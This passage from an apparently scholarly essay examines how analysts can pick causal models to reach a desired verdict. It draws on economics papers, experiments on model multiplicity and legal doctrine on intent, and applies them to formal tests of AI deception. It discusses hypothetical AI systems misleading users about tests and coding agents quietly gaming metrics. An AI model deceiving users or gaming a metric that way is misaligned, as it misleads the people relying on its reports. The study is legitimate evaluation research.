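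An earlier draft, *Cheating with (Recursive) Models* (2019), defends this modest check by arguing that lay people can monitor single variables much more easily than correlations. They will distrust, for example, a model that predicts volatile inflation where inflation has been stable. The draft's main example is a drug company that wants to show that a higher dose correlates with better ten-year survival. Measuring that correlation directly would take ten years. But the company can quickly measure how the dose correlates with various biomarkers, and it can use past records to find how those biomarkers correlate with survival. It can therefore fit the chain dose → biomarker → survival, using whichever biomarker it chooses.

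In such a chain, the model estimates the correlation between dose and survival as the product of the correlations along the two links. If dose and survival are actually uncorrelated, a biomarker that follows the dose closely cannot also follow survival closely. The two link correlations, ρ₁₂ and ρ₂₃, must satisfy ρ₁₂² + ρ₂₃² ≤ 1. Their product is largest, at 0.5, when both equal 1/√2 (about 0.71), which happens when the biomarker is an equal mixture of dose and survival. With one intermediate variable, then, the analyst can turn a true correlation of zero into an estimate of at most 0.5.

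For a true correlation *r* and a model with *n* variables in all, the largest correlation the analyst can produce is

$$\left(\cos\frac{\arccos r}{n-1}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The formula has a geometric meaning. If we picture each variable as an arrow of length one, the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so uncorrelated variables are at right angles. The analyst's best strategy is to space the arrows for the intermediate variables at equal angles between the first and last arrows. One intermediate variable splits 90° into two angles of 45°, and cos² 45° is 0.5.

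Adding variables makes the angles narrower. For a narrow angle, the cosine falls short of 1 by about half the square of the angle. Doubling the number of links therefore cuts the loss at each link to about a quarter, and the total loss to about a half. As the chain grows, the loss shrinks towards zero and the false correlation approaches 1. This happens even if the true correlation is negative:

| Variables in the model | Largest estimate if the true correlation is 0 | Largest estimate if it is −0.5 |
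|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 101 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

These are worst cases, and an analyst can reach them only if variables with the right correlations exist. Eliaz and colleagues used country-level data from the World Health Organization to test how likely that is. Urban population and men's deaths from liver cancer have a correlation of 0.05. A model that places coal consumption between them estimates the correlation at 0.43, and the story linking cities, coal and cancer is believable. The false correlations were modest when the analyst could choose from only ten candidate variables, but came close to the limit of 0.5 when there were hundreds.

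Anyone with the same data could have exposed the coal model by checking the correlation, which was 0.05. The drug company is less likely to be caught, because nobody has the data on dose and survival yet. The bound therefore applies to an audience that cannot look at the two variables together or doesn't think to.

### When a wrong graph gets the averages right

A wrong causal graph does not always mislead. In *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?*, Spiegler considers a person who fits a causal graph to long-run data, observes one variable and estimates the others. The estimates are right on average for every true distribution if and only if the graph is *perfect*, meaning that any two direct causes of the same variable are themselves joined by an arrow.

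In Spiegler's example, a central bank wants to raise output but can do so only through inflation that the public does not expect. The public believes that the bank's actions and the level of output are two separate causes of inflation. Because these causes are unconnected, the public's causal graph is imperfect, and the bank can find a strategy that makes the public underestimate inflation on average. If the public believed instead that the bank's actions affect inflation and inflation affects output, the graph would be perfect. It might still be wrong, but the bank would have no strategy that could bias the public's average forecasts.

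Perfection should not be a requirement for causal models. Every variable in the drug company's chain has at most one direct cause, so the chain is automatically perfect, yet chains produce the largest false correlations. Spiegler's condition prevents false averages but not false correlations. It also excludes good models, such as the correct graph of the war game, which is imperfect because S's type and T's decision both affect S's payoff and no arrow joins them. Adding an arrow from S's type to T's decision would mean that T observes the type, and then S could not fool T at all.

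Spiegler also points out that perfect graphs are the only ones in which observational data cannot settle the direction of any arrow. The same records would fit a chain running from survival through the biomarker to dose. A modeller who wants to avoid contradiction therefore has a reason to prefer a graph whose arrows such data cannot test.

### Audiences that look for the best fit

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) shows that audiences often can't protect themselves by accepting whichever model fits the data best, because the persuader has already seen the data and can tailor a model to fit.

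"Using Models to Persuade" describes an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. Suppose the true chance of success is the same every time, and an investor starts out thinking every value of it equally likely. The investor should then give the next company a 57% chance of success. But somebody who wants the investor's money can suggest that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. Under that model the chance is 80%, and the model also fits the record better. The probability of this exact record is 1.7% under the true model and 8.3% under the false one, so an investor who goes by fit will choose the false one.

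A persuader can move people only so far, because a model that fits very well makes the data unsurprising, and unsurprising data give people little reason to change their minds. The persuader therefore has to trade fit against the size of the effect. There is more room to persuade when the true model fits badly, as it does when events are mostly random. More data may not help, since the persuader can claim that something changed at more points in a longer record. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that if the investor will consider any model, a persuader can raise the forecast to 99% with one that fits the record as well as the true model does.

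Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026), in *Causal Persuasion*, study a more careful audience, one that accepts a causal claim only if the data rule out every rival explanation. This audience sees accurate data, but only on the variables that the persuader chooses to disclose. They prove that the persuader can never convince this audience that a causal arrow runs opposite to its true direction. But the persuader can sometimes pass off a mere correlation as a cause, and one or two well-chosen variables may be enough.

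In their example, an MBA has no effect on earnings. People with more ability and better social skills are more likely to have an MBA and also earn more, so MBAs and earnings are correlated. A business school tells an employee about a third variable, job experience. The employee sees that experience is unrelated to having an MBA overall, but related to it among people with the same earnings. Of all the causal graphs containing just these three variables, the only one that fits this pattern has both the MBA and experience raising earnings. The employee therefore concludes that an MBA raises earnings, which is false even though the data are true and the employee reasoned correctly from them.

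This mistake is harder to correct than to make, because the false arrow disappears only when the employer discloses every common cause. If the employer discloses only that ability affects both education and earnings, the MBA and earnings remain correlated among people of equal ability, because social skills still connect them. In a dispute about deception, that would favour whoever wants to show that a system's statement influenced somebody. Evaluators in a laboratory can avoid the problem by changing the statement at random and watching what happens.

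### Reversing single decisions

Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested motivated model choice experimentally in *Adversarial Multiplicity*. It was already known that machine-learning models with the same overall accuracy often give different predictions for the same person. A company defending a refused loan, for example, could look for an accurate model whose prediction supports the refusal.

They distinguish two ways of doing this. In *soft manipulation*, somebody trains many models in ordinary, defensible ways and reports the one that gives the desired answer. In *hard manipulation*, somebody trains a model normally and then edits its internal numbers directly. Soft manipulation is closer to strategic model choice, since each model is defensible on its own.

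The experiments used four public datasets common in fairness research. They cover about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit, 5,278 criminal defendants in Florida, 48,842 people from the US census and 1,000 German loan applicants. For each dataset, Chou and colleagues ran a standard search and took the most accurate model as the reference, as a disinterested analyst would. Then they trained between 2,398 and 2,782 models and kept those whose error was within a set tolerance of the reference model's. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened.

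The table gives the share of people in the test data for whom at least one of the remaining models reversed the reference model's decision.

| Decision | 0.1% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 1% tolerance, several measures | 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a home-equity applicant repay? | 0% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| Will a defendant be rearrested? | 25.4% | 38.4% | 22.9% | 75.8% |
| Does a person earn over $50,000? | 1.7% | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
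| Is a German applicant a good risk? | 41.5% | 48.5% | 35.0% | 68.5% |

At 1% tolerance, a motivated party could therefore reverse the decision for nearly half of the German applicants but for fewer than one in twenty people in the census data. The German test set has only 200 people, and only 26 models met the 1% tolerance, so the higher German figure did not come from a large search. Reversing different people's decisions may take different models, but a party with a single case needs only one model that reverses it.

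For the "several measures" column, a model also had to rank people nearly as well as the best model, give probabilities that matched observed rates, and, where the data allowed a comparison, treat protected groups no worse than the reference model did. These requirements reduced the share of reversible decisions by between a quarter and two fifths, but did not come close to eliminating them.

Hard manipulation had a much larger effect. With the error still within 1%, Chou and colleagues could reverse the decision for all but one person in the data they used to score the models. They prove that this is possible whenever a model is flexible enough, which in practice means large enough.

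### An estimate of climate damage

Chou and colleagues also examined a result averaged over thousands of cases, which might seem safer than a decision about one person. They estimated how much climate change contributes to extreme wildfire growth in California, a figure that could matter in lawsuits against companies that emit carbon. They used 17,910 days of fire data from 2003 to 2020, including 380 days on which a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres.

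A model trained on present conditions estimates how likely such growth is now and how likely it would have been in a pre-industrial climate. The *fraction of attributable risk* is 1 minus the ratio of the pre-industrial probability to the present one. The reference model gave 0.32, meaning that climate change accounts for about a third of today's risk.

Chou and colleagues could move the estimate anywhere between −0.11 and 0.48 by choosing among models within 1% of the reference model's error. An estimate of −0.11 would mean that climate change made extreme growth less likely, which they call physically implausible. When they used several measures of performance, the range narrowed to between 0.01 and 0.32. The extra measures ruled out negative estimates and any above the reference value, but a defendant could still have reduced the estimate to almost nothing. Direct editing produced estimates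 between −15.3 and 1.0, or between 0.04 and 1.00 with the extra measures.

Single days were easier to move than the average. Within the 1% tolerance, some model reversed the sign of the estimate on 89% of the extreme days, and some model put the estimate above 0.5 on 69% of them. Courts often treat 0.5 as the threshold for finding climate change more likely than not responsible. These two groups must overlap on at least 58% of the extreme days. On those days, a defendant could find an accurate model in which climate change reduced the risk, and a plaintiff could find one in which it was probably responsible. With several measures, the figures fell to 72% and 36%, so the overlap could be as low as 8%.

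### Settling disagreements between models

When two accurate models disagree, a procedure called Reconcile is designed to bring their predictions closer together. It finds groups of cases on which the models differ, compares both models' predictions with what happened in those groups, and corrects whichever model is further off. It repeats this until the models agree on almost all cases.

Chou and colleagues paired the reference model with a second model in two ways. In one, they chose the model that most confidently reversed the decision about a given person, as a motivated party would. In the other, they averaged over all models within the 1% tolerance. For the Florida defendants, both models in the pair ended up with the reversed decision in 31.0% of cases when the second model was chosen to reverse it, and in 7.5% when averaged over all second models. Across the four datasets, this outcome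 was between 2.1 and 6.7 times as common when the second model was chosen to reverse the decision.

Part of that gap arises because an arbitrary partner often agrees with the reference model from the start, which leaves nothing to reverse. Chou and colleagues kept such cases in on purpose, because finding a model that disagrees is part of what the motivated party gains by searching. The comparison therefore measures the advantage from the search as a whole, and doesn't show that Reconcile itself is biased towards hostile models.

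In the census data, Reconcile left the two models disagreeing about 71.1% of people when the second model was adversarial, compared with 16.2% when it was arbitrary. In the other three datasets, the models still disagreed about no more than 18.8% of cases.

### What disclosure would catch

Chou and colleagues also worked out what an auditor could detect at each level of access. They assumed that developers may describe what they did in vague terms such as "model search", but avoid outright lies because penalties for false statements can be severe.

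| What the auditor receives | A model with edited numbers | A model selected from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| The same, plus a chance to query the model | Passes | Passes |
| The same, plus training data and code | Caught | Passes |
| The same, plus a search plan registered beforehand | Caught | Caught |

Auditing the code does not reveal selection among models. The code is genuine, so an auditor who runs it gets exactly the model that the developer reported and does not see the ones that the developer discarded. The auditor has something to compare the result with only if the developer made a commitment before the search.

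Chou and colleagues examined 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, to see how much access auditors get. They used a language model to help find these sources, then read them by hand. The rules cover ten fields, including insurance, hiring, credit, bank risk models, forensic DNA analysis and expert evidence in court. Every field requires some documentation. In most of them, a regulator or court can ask to test the model, and can often obtain code or data as well. In several American cases about DNA software, access extended to the source code. No field requires anyone to register an analysis in advance, though some researchers do so voluntarily.

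### From predictions to deception verdicts

The numbers in these studies don't transfer to deception. The formula for false correlations assumes linear equations, and Chou and colleagues, who worked with tables of data about people and fires, caution that language models may behave differently. More importantly, an analyst can check a prediction against what happened, but the intention test depends on what a system *would* have done had the outcome been guaranteed.

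That difference gives the modeller of intentions more room. In the lending and rearrest data, a motivated party had to stay within a tolerance and could reverse only some decisions. In the war game, the modeller can assume that a weak S prefers to retreat or that it prefers to defend. Both assumptions fit its behaviour equally well but lead to opposite verdicts, so even a tolerance of zero would not help choose between them.

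The results on correlation apply more directly to the requirement that S cause T's decision. An evaluator can usually test this by experiment, but an investigator who arrives later may not be able to. Suppose someone claims that a chatbot's summary led a customer to make a bad investment a year later. If no data link summaries to investments, the investigator may have to reason through an intermediate variable, such as how long customers spent reading. The investigator is then as free to choose that variable as the drug company was to choose its biomarker.

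In the wildfire results, no choice of model could reverse the sign of the average when several performance measures were used, but on most extreme days some model could still reverse that day's estimate. This matters for the definition of deception because Sahbane and colleagues' program reports deception if it finds it in just one setting. A hostile modeller therefore needs a "yes" in only one setting, while a developer needs a "no" in all of them.

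It is not known whether anyone has ever chosen a causal model to obtain a deception verdict. Neither the economic theory nor the experiments document a case. Formal verdicts on commercial AI systems are rare, so there have been few opportunities, and a modeller who chose carefully would leave little evidence. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell how common the practice is even in ordinary machine learning. They base their argument on modellers' ability and incentive to do it. The nearest thing to a precedent they offer is a 2013 US Senate report on JPMorgan Chase's "whale trades", which they cite to support the point that banks may select risk models that make default look less likely.

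The problem can arise even when no person is dishonest. Chou and colleagues warn that a coding agent told to improve some measure could search through models, or edit one, without its user noticing.

### Reputation and rival experts

One could object that experts face more pressure to be honest than this suggests. An expert who uses a contrived model risks embarrassment, and in any serious dispute the other side will present its own model.

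*Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) analyses a lawsuit in which both sides know the same evidence and each proposes a model to explain it. The court picks the model that makes the evidence more likely. If the court judges this perfectly, both sides have to propose the one model that makes the evidence most likely, since the opponent could beat any other with a model that fits slightly better. In theory, competition between two biased parties then produces the result an impartial expert would reach.

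If the court makes errors, each side does better by moving away from the most likely model, because it may still win, and would gain more if it did. The court's average decision then leans towards the side whose model is less likely and more extreme. This bias disappears as the court gets better at comparing models or as evidence accumulates.

Neither improvement would help with the two payoffs in the war game, because they explain S's behaviour equally well. Froeb and colleagues assume that one model explains the evidence best, and in their analysis even a perfect court has to choose at random between tied models.

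Schwartzstein and Sunderam are more pessimistic about rival persuaders. If one persuader wants the investor to invest, another wants the opposite, and the investor will consider any model, competition drives both towards models that make the past record look inevitable. The investor then learns nothing from the record and returns to the initial estimate of 50%, though the right answer is 57%. Somebody who only wants the investor to reach the right answer may do better with a false model that fits well than with the true one. A persuader can push the forecast to 99% against an honest opponent who insists on the true model, but only to 76% against an opponent who is willing to use any model that leads to the correct forecast.

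Experimental evidence gives the objection more support. Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, asked people to choose between two advisers who each based an investment recommendation on a causal model. Participants could check the models against 18 charts of data. About three fifths consistently rejected models that contradicted the data, and they worked out for themselves which charts to look at. Another fifth caught only the errors that showed up in simple correlations, and the last fifth made no consistent use of the data, and tripling the stakes did not change these results.

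So most people who have the data in front of them are less naive than the audience Eliaz and colleagues imagine, which checks only one variable at a time. Many of these participants would probably have seen through the coal model. But they could do so well only because the models, unlike the two payoffs in the war game, made different predictions, and the charts showed which predictions were wrong.

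Reputation is a similarly limited safeguard. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that their main results still hold when the audience distrusts biased advisers and requires their models to fit the data better. The entrepreneur example suggests why. The false model there makes the record five times as likely as the true model does, so an investor who required a biased adviser's model to fit four times as well would still accept it. They also find that having to keep proposing models as new data arrive sometimes restrains advisers and sometimes gives them more freedom.

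A contrived model can damage an expert's reputation only if somebody recognizes it as contrived. Sceptical colleagues are likely to notice if a model contradicts the data or contains an edit that is visible in the code. They are much less likely to notice if the expert tried forty reasonable models and reported one, because they will get the same answer when they repeat the reported analysis.

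## Stating the charge: how courts fix the description of an intended act

One way to limit a modeller's freedom is to settle exactly what the system is alleged to have done before anyone models it. This is difficult because every act has many true descriptions, and a person may intend it under some of them but not others. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave an example in *Intention* (1957) of a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but may not know that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith. If he doesn't know that the plank is Smith's, he is sawing a plank intentionally but sawing Smith's plank unintentionally.

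In *Plain Meaning and Linguistics*, an article on how to read criminal statutes, Moore borrows an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Oedipus looks for the man who killed Laius, unaware that he is that man. "Oedipus looked for the killer" and "the killer looked for the killer" are both true, but only the first describes what he did intentionally. On Moore's analysis, "he did A intentionally" means both that A accurately describes what he did and that he thought of his act as A at the time.

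Choosing a variable in a causal model means choosing how to describe an act. The war game has a variable for whether T attacks, so an analyst can ask whether S intended T to hold off, which would be impossible if the only variable for T's conduct recorded a daily report. Criminal courts have faced the same difficulty for centuries and have developed several ways to limit who chooses the description and when.

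### Elements

A crime consists of elements, the separate things a prosecutor has to prove. Section 1.13 of the Model Penal Code, which American legal scholars published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, defines an element as conduct, a surrounding circumstance or a result. It must also be part of the definition of the offence, establish the required state of mind, rule out an excuse or another defence, or show that the court has jurisdiction. Open Casebook's *The Structure of Crimes*, a set of teaching materials, reprints the text. The Code calls an element "material" if it bears on the harm the law aims to prevent or on a justification for causing it, rather than on a matter such as a filing deadline.

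Minnesota's assault statute shows how the elements of an offence fix the description of an intended act. One form of assault is an act done with intent to cause another person fear of immediate bodily harm or death. The legislature has already chosen fear as the result that matters, so a man who waves a knife at a neighbour can't escape liability by saying he only meant to move his arm, and the prosecutor doesn't have to show he thought of himself as committing "an assault".

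Legislatures often leave part of the description unsettled, however. Moore discusses a federal law against "knowingly" transporting a visual depiction if its production involved a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The question was whether the accused had to know that a minor was involved, or only that he was transporting a depiction. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the grammar confined "knowingly" to the transporting. The majority of the Supreme Court disagreed, and Moore sides with them. He argues that the grammar permits their reading, and that a child's involvement is too central to the evil of the offence for a court to convict someone who didn't know about it.

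Moore adds that the accused needn't think of his act in the statute's words. Someone who knows he is carrying a videotape, but doesn't believe that a videotape counts as a "visual depiction", still knows what the law requires him to know. So it should be no defense for a developer that its system's working notes called a false report a "summary".

In *Schad v. Arizona* (1991), which Open Casebook also reprints, the Supreme Court came close to admitting that it could not say how general an element of a crime should be. Police had found Schad driving a dead man's Cadillac. The prosecutor argued that Schad had either planned the killing or killed the man during a robbery, and the trial judge let the jurors convict without agreeing on which. Schad objected that these were two different crimes. The Court upheld the conviction, with four of the nine justices joining the main opinion.

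Those four justices considered a lower court's test for a law that listed six things a person must not do with a stolen vehicle. The lower court had sorted the six into "housing" the vehicle (receiving, concealing, storing) and "marketing" it (bartering, selling, disposing), and required jurors to agree on which group applied. But another judge could as easily put all six into one group called trafficking, and the justices concluded that they had "no a priori standard to determine what level of generality is appropriate". They did rule out the extreme case, in which a state charges a person simply with "Crime" and any combination of findings about embezzlement, reckless driving, murder or littering is enough to convict.

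"The system was deceptive" is a similarly vague charge. Three reviewers could all accept it while disagreeing about what the system did. One might think that a coding assistant misled its user about test results, another about which files it had changed, and the third about how long the work took.

### Holding the accuser to the charge

An indictment, the formal accusation in a serious criminal case, applies the general elements of a crime to one person. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Stirone v. United States* (1960), a union official, Nicholas Stirone, had extorted about $31,000 from William Rider, who was supplying concrete for a new steel plant in Pennsylvania. This was a federal crime only if it interfered with commerce between states. The grand jury, the group of citizens who approve such charges, had named only the commerce in sand that Rider brought in from outside Pennsylvania to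 make his concrete. At trial, the judge also admitted evidence that the finished plant would ship steel to other states, and he told the jurors that interference with either the sand or the steel shipments would be enough.

The justices agreed that the sand alone could have supported the conviction, but they reversed it because the jurors might have relied on the steel, and nobody could know whether the grand jury would have charged that. They held that when an indictment names one kind of commerce, "a conviction must rest on that charge and not another".

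The Court objected that the description had changed after the people responsible for choosing it had finished, so it didn't need to decide whether the steel theory was sound. A rule against such changes is useful when several descriptions are defensible, because nobody has to say which is best.

The same opinion discusses an 1887 case about deception. A grand jury had accused Bain of making a false statement with intent to deceive both the Comptroller of the Currency and an agent who was examining a bank. The trial judge struck the Comptroller from the indictment so that the prosecution would not have to prove intent to deceive him. The Supreme Court held that the judge had no power to do so. The Court relaxed this rule in *United States v. Miller* (1985), allowing a conviction on proof of a narrower fraud than the one charged, provided the indictment had fully set out the narrower fraud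 too. Courts today would therefore probably let a prosecutor drop the Comptroller, but not add a third person.

That distinction suits charges against AI systems. An auditor who alleges that a coding assistant misled both its user and the user's manager could drop the claim about the manager and pursue only the one about the user. But if the evidence for both claims failed, the auditor could not then allege that the assistant had misled a regulator.

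The defendants in *Russell v. United States* (1962) had refused to answer questions from congressional committees. Refusing was a crime only if the question was pertinent to the subject under inquiry. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the convictions because the indictments had not identified that subject. Whether an answer misleads likewise depends on what the person asking was trying to find out, so a charge of deception should state that.

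A charge against an AI system should bind both the accuser and the developer to its description of the act. An indictment restrains only the prosecutor, and the defence can describe events as it likes. That is not enough in a dispute over causal models, because the developer can also gain by changing the description, for example by answering a charge about "S is strong" with a model about "S is defending".

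### The bomber who wants only the insurance money

Suppose a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance on his cargo. He would be glad if the passengers survived, but he knows they almost certainly won't. Did he intend to kill them?

Under the formal intention test, the bomber did not intend to kill the passengers. If they were certain to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb, because he would still want the money. By the same test, Bob, who burned his garage and destroyed Alice's car, did not intend to destroy the car. Both men avoid a finding of intent because their aims are described narrowly.

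English judges dealt with this by looking at what the accused foresaw. In *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a father had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the child's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the boy. The trial judge told the jury they could still find the intention required for murder if the father had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, quashed the murder conviction and substituted manslaughter because foreseeing a substantial risk was not enough. But the judges approved an earlier direction to juries, whose effect Lord Steyn summarized as "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result".

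It took the courts decades to reach that threshold. In an earlier case, a woman had burned down a rival's house and killed the children inside. Three judges of the House of Lords upheld her murder conviction, but one required her to have foreseen death or serious injury as highly probable, another as probable, and the third as a serious risk. The position is still not completely settled. According to a case summary from LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, the court in a later appeal (*R v Matthews and Alleyne*, 2003) denied that *Woollin* had laid down a rule of substantive law. On this view, jurors cannot find intention unless they find that the defendant foresaw the result as virtually certain, but that foresight doesn't oblige them to find intention.

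American law contains both approaches. Crump, in *What Does Intent Mean?*, imagines a killer who testifies that he knew his act would cause a death and didn't care. Under the Model Penal Code, he killed "knowingly" but not "purposely", because he did not consciously desire the death. The Code's definition of murder covers both. For civil claims, under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a person intends a consequence if he aims at it or knows that it is substantially certain. A company that knows its smelter is dropping harmful particles on its neighbours therefore intends the damage even if it regrets it, but a police officer who chases a suspect knowing only that a crash is quite likely does not intend a crash.

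In the war game, one of the modeller's most useful freedoms is deciding whether a weak S prefers defending or retreating. A foresight rule would make that preference irrelevant, because a weak S that knows its type, and knows that T holds off whenever it sees a defender, can be certain that T will be misled.

The verdict then depends on which result S has to foresee. An S that can't observe its type still knows that T will hold off. Under a rule about T's *decision*, S would therefore count as intending that result, and could be convicted even though it didn't know whether it was strong. Under a rule about T's *false belief*, the same S foresees only a 10% chance of misleading T, which is far from virtual certainty. The false belief is the better choice, partly because the formal definition has no other check that S meant to produce one.

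A foresight rule also has drawbacks. In *Woollin*, Lord Steyn acknowledged that it might not cover a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team, since the terrorist may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. He thought this tolerable because a manslaughter conviction was available and could carry a life sentence. The formal definition of deception provides no lesser verdict. A charge could add one by listing purposeful deception and knowing misleading as separate counts, so reviewers wouldn't have to either call a habitual bluffer a deceiver or clear it completely.

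The rule is also too broad when large numbers of people are involved. Crump takes up the Restatement's example of a landowner who commissions a high-rise building and can predict that some workers will be seriously injured. It would be absurd to say that the landowner intends those injuries, so the commentary limits the knowledge test to harm to a particular victim or to someone in a small class of people. Crump objects that nobody has defined "small", and that an employer who exposes thousands of workers to poison could escape a finding of intent that would apply if he had exposed three.

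This problem is extreme for chatbots. If one reader in a million misunderstands an honest answer, a system that gives it to ten million people will almost certainly mislead somebody. A charge based on foresight should therefore identify the person or conversation concerned and depend on what the system could foresee in that case.

### The stolen video recorder and the fake heroin

In *Anderton v Ryan* (1985), the House of Lords had to decide which description of an attempted crime counts. Mrs Ryan had bought a video recorder that she believed was stolen, but for the purposes of the case everyone assumed that it was not. Whether she was guilty of attempting to handle stolen goods depended on whether her act was described by what happened, as buying a recorder, which is legal, or as she saw it, as buying stolen property. The judges acquitted her by a majority.

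In *Regina v Shivpuri* (1986), the House of Lords overruled *Anderton v Ryan*, which it had decided just over a year earlier. The defendant had agreed, for £1,000, to receive a suitcase of smuggled drugs and distribute the contents. Officers arrested him with a package of powder in his shoulder bag, and he confessed to dealing in what he thought was heroin or cannabis. A laboratory then found that the powder was snuff or something equally harmless. The Lords still upheld his conviction.

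Lord Bridge had written one of the two main opinions for Mrs Ryan, in which he called her purchase "objectively innocent". He now explained that this reasoning was wrong because any attempt that fails is innocent in that sense. A man may lawfully stab his own bolster in a bed, but whether he has attempted murder depends on whether he mistook it for his enemy.

Lord Bridge also considered whether he could rescue the earlier decision by saying that Mrs Ryan's dominant intention was to buy a cheap recorder and that her belief that it was stolen was incidental. He could think of no test by which a jury could tell a dominant intention from an incidental belief. The theory also conflicted with the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, under which a court judges the accused as if the facts had been what he believed them to be. If the recorder had been stolen and Mrs Ryan had known it, she could not have defended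 herself by saying she was mainly interested in the price.

The judges still did not all agree on what Mrs Ryan had intended. Lord Hailsham agreed that Shivpuri was guilty, but said he could have reached this result without overruling the earlier case. As he saw it, Mrs Ryan's only intention was to buy a particular recorder at a very low price, and her belief that it was stolen was not part of that intention. Shivpuri, by contrast, intended throughout to evade customs.

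Behavioural tests of AI systems often resemble the case of Shivpuri's suitcase. An evaluator invents a user, a task and a convenient lie, then reads what the system reports. The evaluator believes nothing false, so under the formal definition the system has deceived nobody. Under the reasoning in *Anderton v Ryan*, the inquiry would end there, but under the reasoning in *Shivpuri*, the evaluator should ask what the system would have been doing if the invented situation had been real.

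The second approach amounts to building the causal model around the world as the system represents it, which is the usual way to judge intent. It makes sense of such tests, but both the charge and the verdict should be *attempted* deception. It also gives the developer a legitimate defence if the system had worked out that it was in a test, just as a man who stabs a bolster knowing that it is a bolster has not attempted murder.

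Lord Bridge regretted overlooking a warning from the Law Commission, which had proposed the reform. The Commission had foreseen that somebody who bought suspiciously cheap goods could in theory be guilty. It thought a prosecution unrealistic, but Mrs Ryan was prosecuted. A broad charge of attempted deception also risks being used in trivial cases, because rivals and litigants have even less reason than prosecutors to let them go.

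### True but misleading answers

*Bronston v. United States* (1973) concerned Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt. At a hearing where he testified under oath, a lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied, also truthfully, that the company had once had an account in Zurich for about six months. But he had held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, and his answer suggested that he had never had one.

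The Supreme Court unanimously reversed Bronston's perjury conviction. Asked about himself, Bronston had answered about his company, and in the Court's view the lawyer should have noticed and asked again. The justices held the questioner responsible for asking precise questions, and did not want jurors guessing whether a witness meant to mislead with an answer that was true but unresponsive.

This works in a courtroom because the questioner is a trained lawyer who can follow up at once. An evaluator is in much the same position, and can even restart the conversation with a better question. If an evaluator asks an assistant whether the tests passed, and later complains that the tests were worthless, it is fair to reply that the evaluator should have asked about them. But an ordinary user who relies on an assistant to write code may not know enough to ask which tests it ran, and a literal answer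 that exploits that gap in knowledge can satisfy the formal definition of deception.

*Bronston* is therefore a good rule for people who run evaluations but a poor one for judging what happened to customers. In either case, the charge should quote the question and answer word for word, so that reviewers can see whether the proposition at issue was ever raised.

### Kelman's criticism

*Interpretive Construction in the Substantive Criminal Law* (Kelman, 1981) argues that courts usually have no reasons for the descriptions they adopt, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. Kelman divides legal argument into two phases. In the first, interpretive construction, lawyers decide which facts are relevant and how to characterize them. In the second, they reason impressively from those facts to a result. The outcome depends mostly on the first phase, which hardly anybody examines.

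The time frame a court chooses can change how it describes an act. In *Martin v. State*, police arrested a drunk man at home and took him onto a public highway, where he was loud and profane. An Alabama court reversed his conviction for public drunkenness because he had not gone there voluntarily. In *People v. Decina*, a driver had an epileptic seizure and his car killed several people. He was unconscious at the time, but New York's highest court treated him as culpable because he had chosen to drive knowing that he might have a seizure.

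The New York judges looked back to an earlier choice, but the Alabama judges did not. Kelman points out that Martin might have been arrested for something he had chosen to do at home, such as beating his wife, and that being hauled outside by the police is a fairly predictable consequence. If the Alabama court had used the longer time frame, it could have upheld his conviction. It never had to reject this argument, because the way it described the facts kept the argument from coming up.

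The breadth of an intention can vary just as freely. In *Wilson v. State*, a man altered the figures on a cheque but not the words. An appeal court cleared him of attempted forgery because forgery required a material alteration, and this wasn't one. In *People v. Jaffe*, a man tried to buy stolen goods that the police had already recovered, so they were no longer stolen. He was also cleared, but two leading commentators, Wayne LaFave and Austin Scott, argued that only Wilson should have been, since what Jaffe intended to do was a crime.

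Kelman replies that they described Wilson narrowly, as intending to change some numbers, and Jaffe broadly, as intending to receive stolen property. If we reverse the descriptions, the results reverse too. Under a broad description, Wilson intended to get money from a bank by successfully altering a cheque, which is forgery. Under a narrow one, Jaffe intended to receive the particular goods in front of him, which were not stolen.

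Of the tests he criticizes, the one proposed by the scholar George Fletcher is the most relevant here because it closely resembles the formal intention test. Fletcher asks whether the accused would have changed course if he had known that one of his assumptions was false. By this test, a man who fixes a tap on Sunday, thinking it is Saturday, is not trying to *fix a tap on Saturday* unless the day matters to him. A pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket is trying to *take money from a full pocket*, because he wouldn't have bothered had he known it was empty. Jaffe wasn't trying to *receive stolen property*, because he would have been happy to get the same goods legally.

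Kelman observes that Fletcher chose the words in italics. If we say the pickpocket was trying to *steal money from a pocket*, he also doesn't care whether taking the money counts as stealing, and the test clears him. If we say Wilson was trying to *get money by an effective alteration*, the test convicts him, because he would not have altered the figures if he had known that doing so was useless. A counterfactual test gives a definite answer only after somebody has supplied the description to be tested. The same is true of asking whether S would switch policies if an outcome were guaranteed.

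A version of the time-frame problem also arises in the war game, where one must choose whether to judge separately the battles in which S is weak or to average over all battles.

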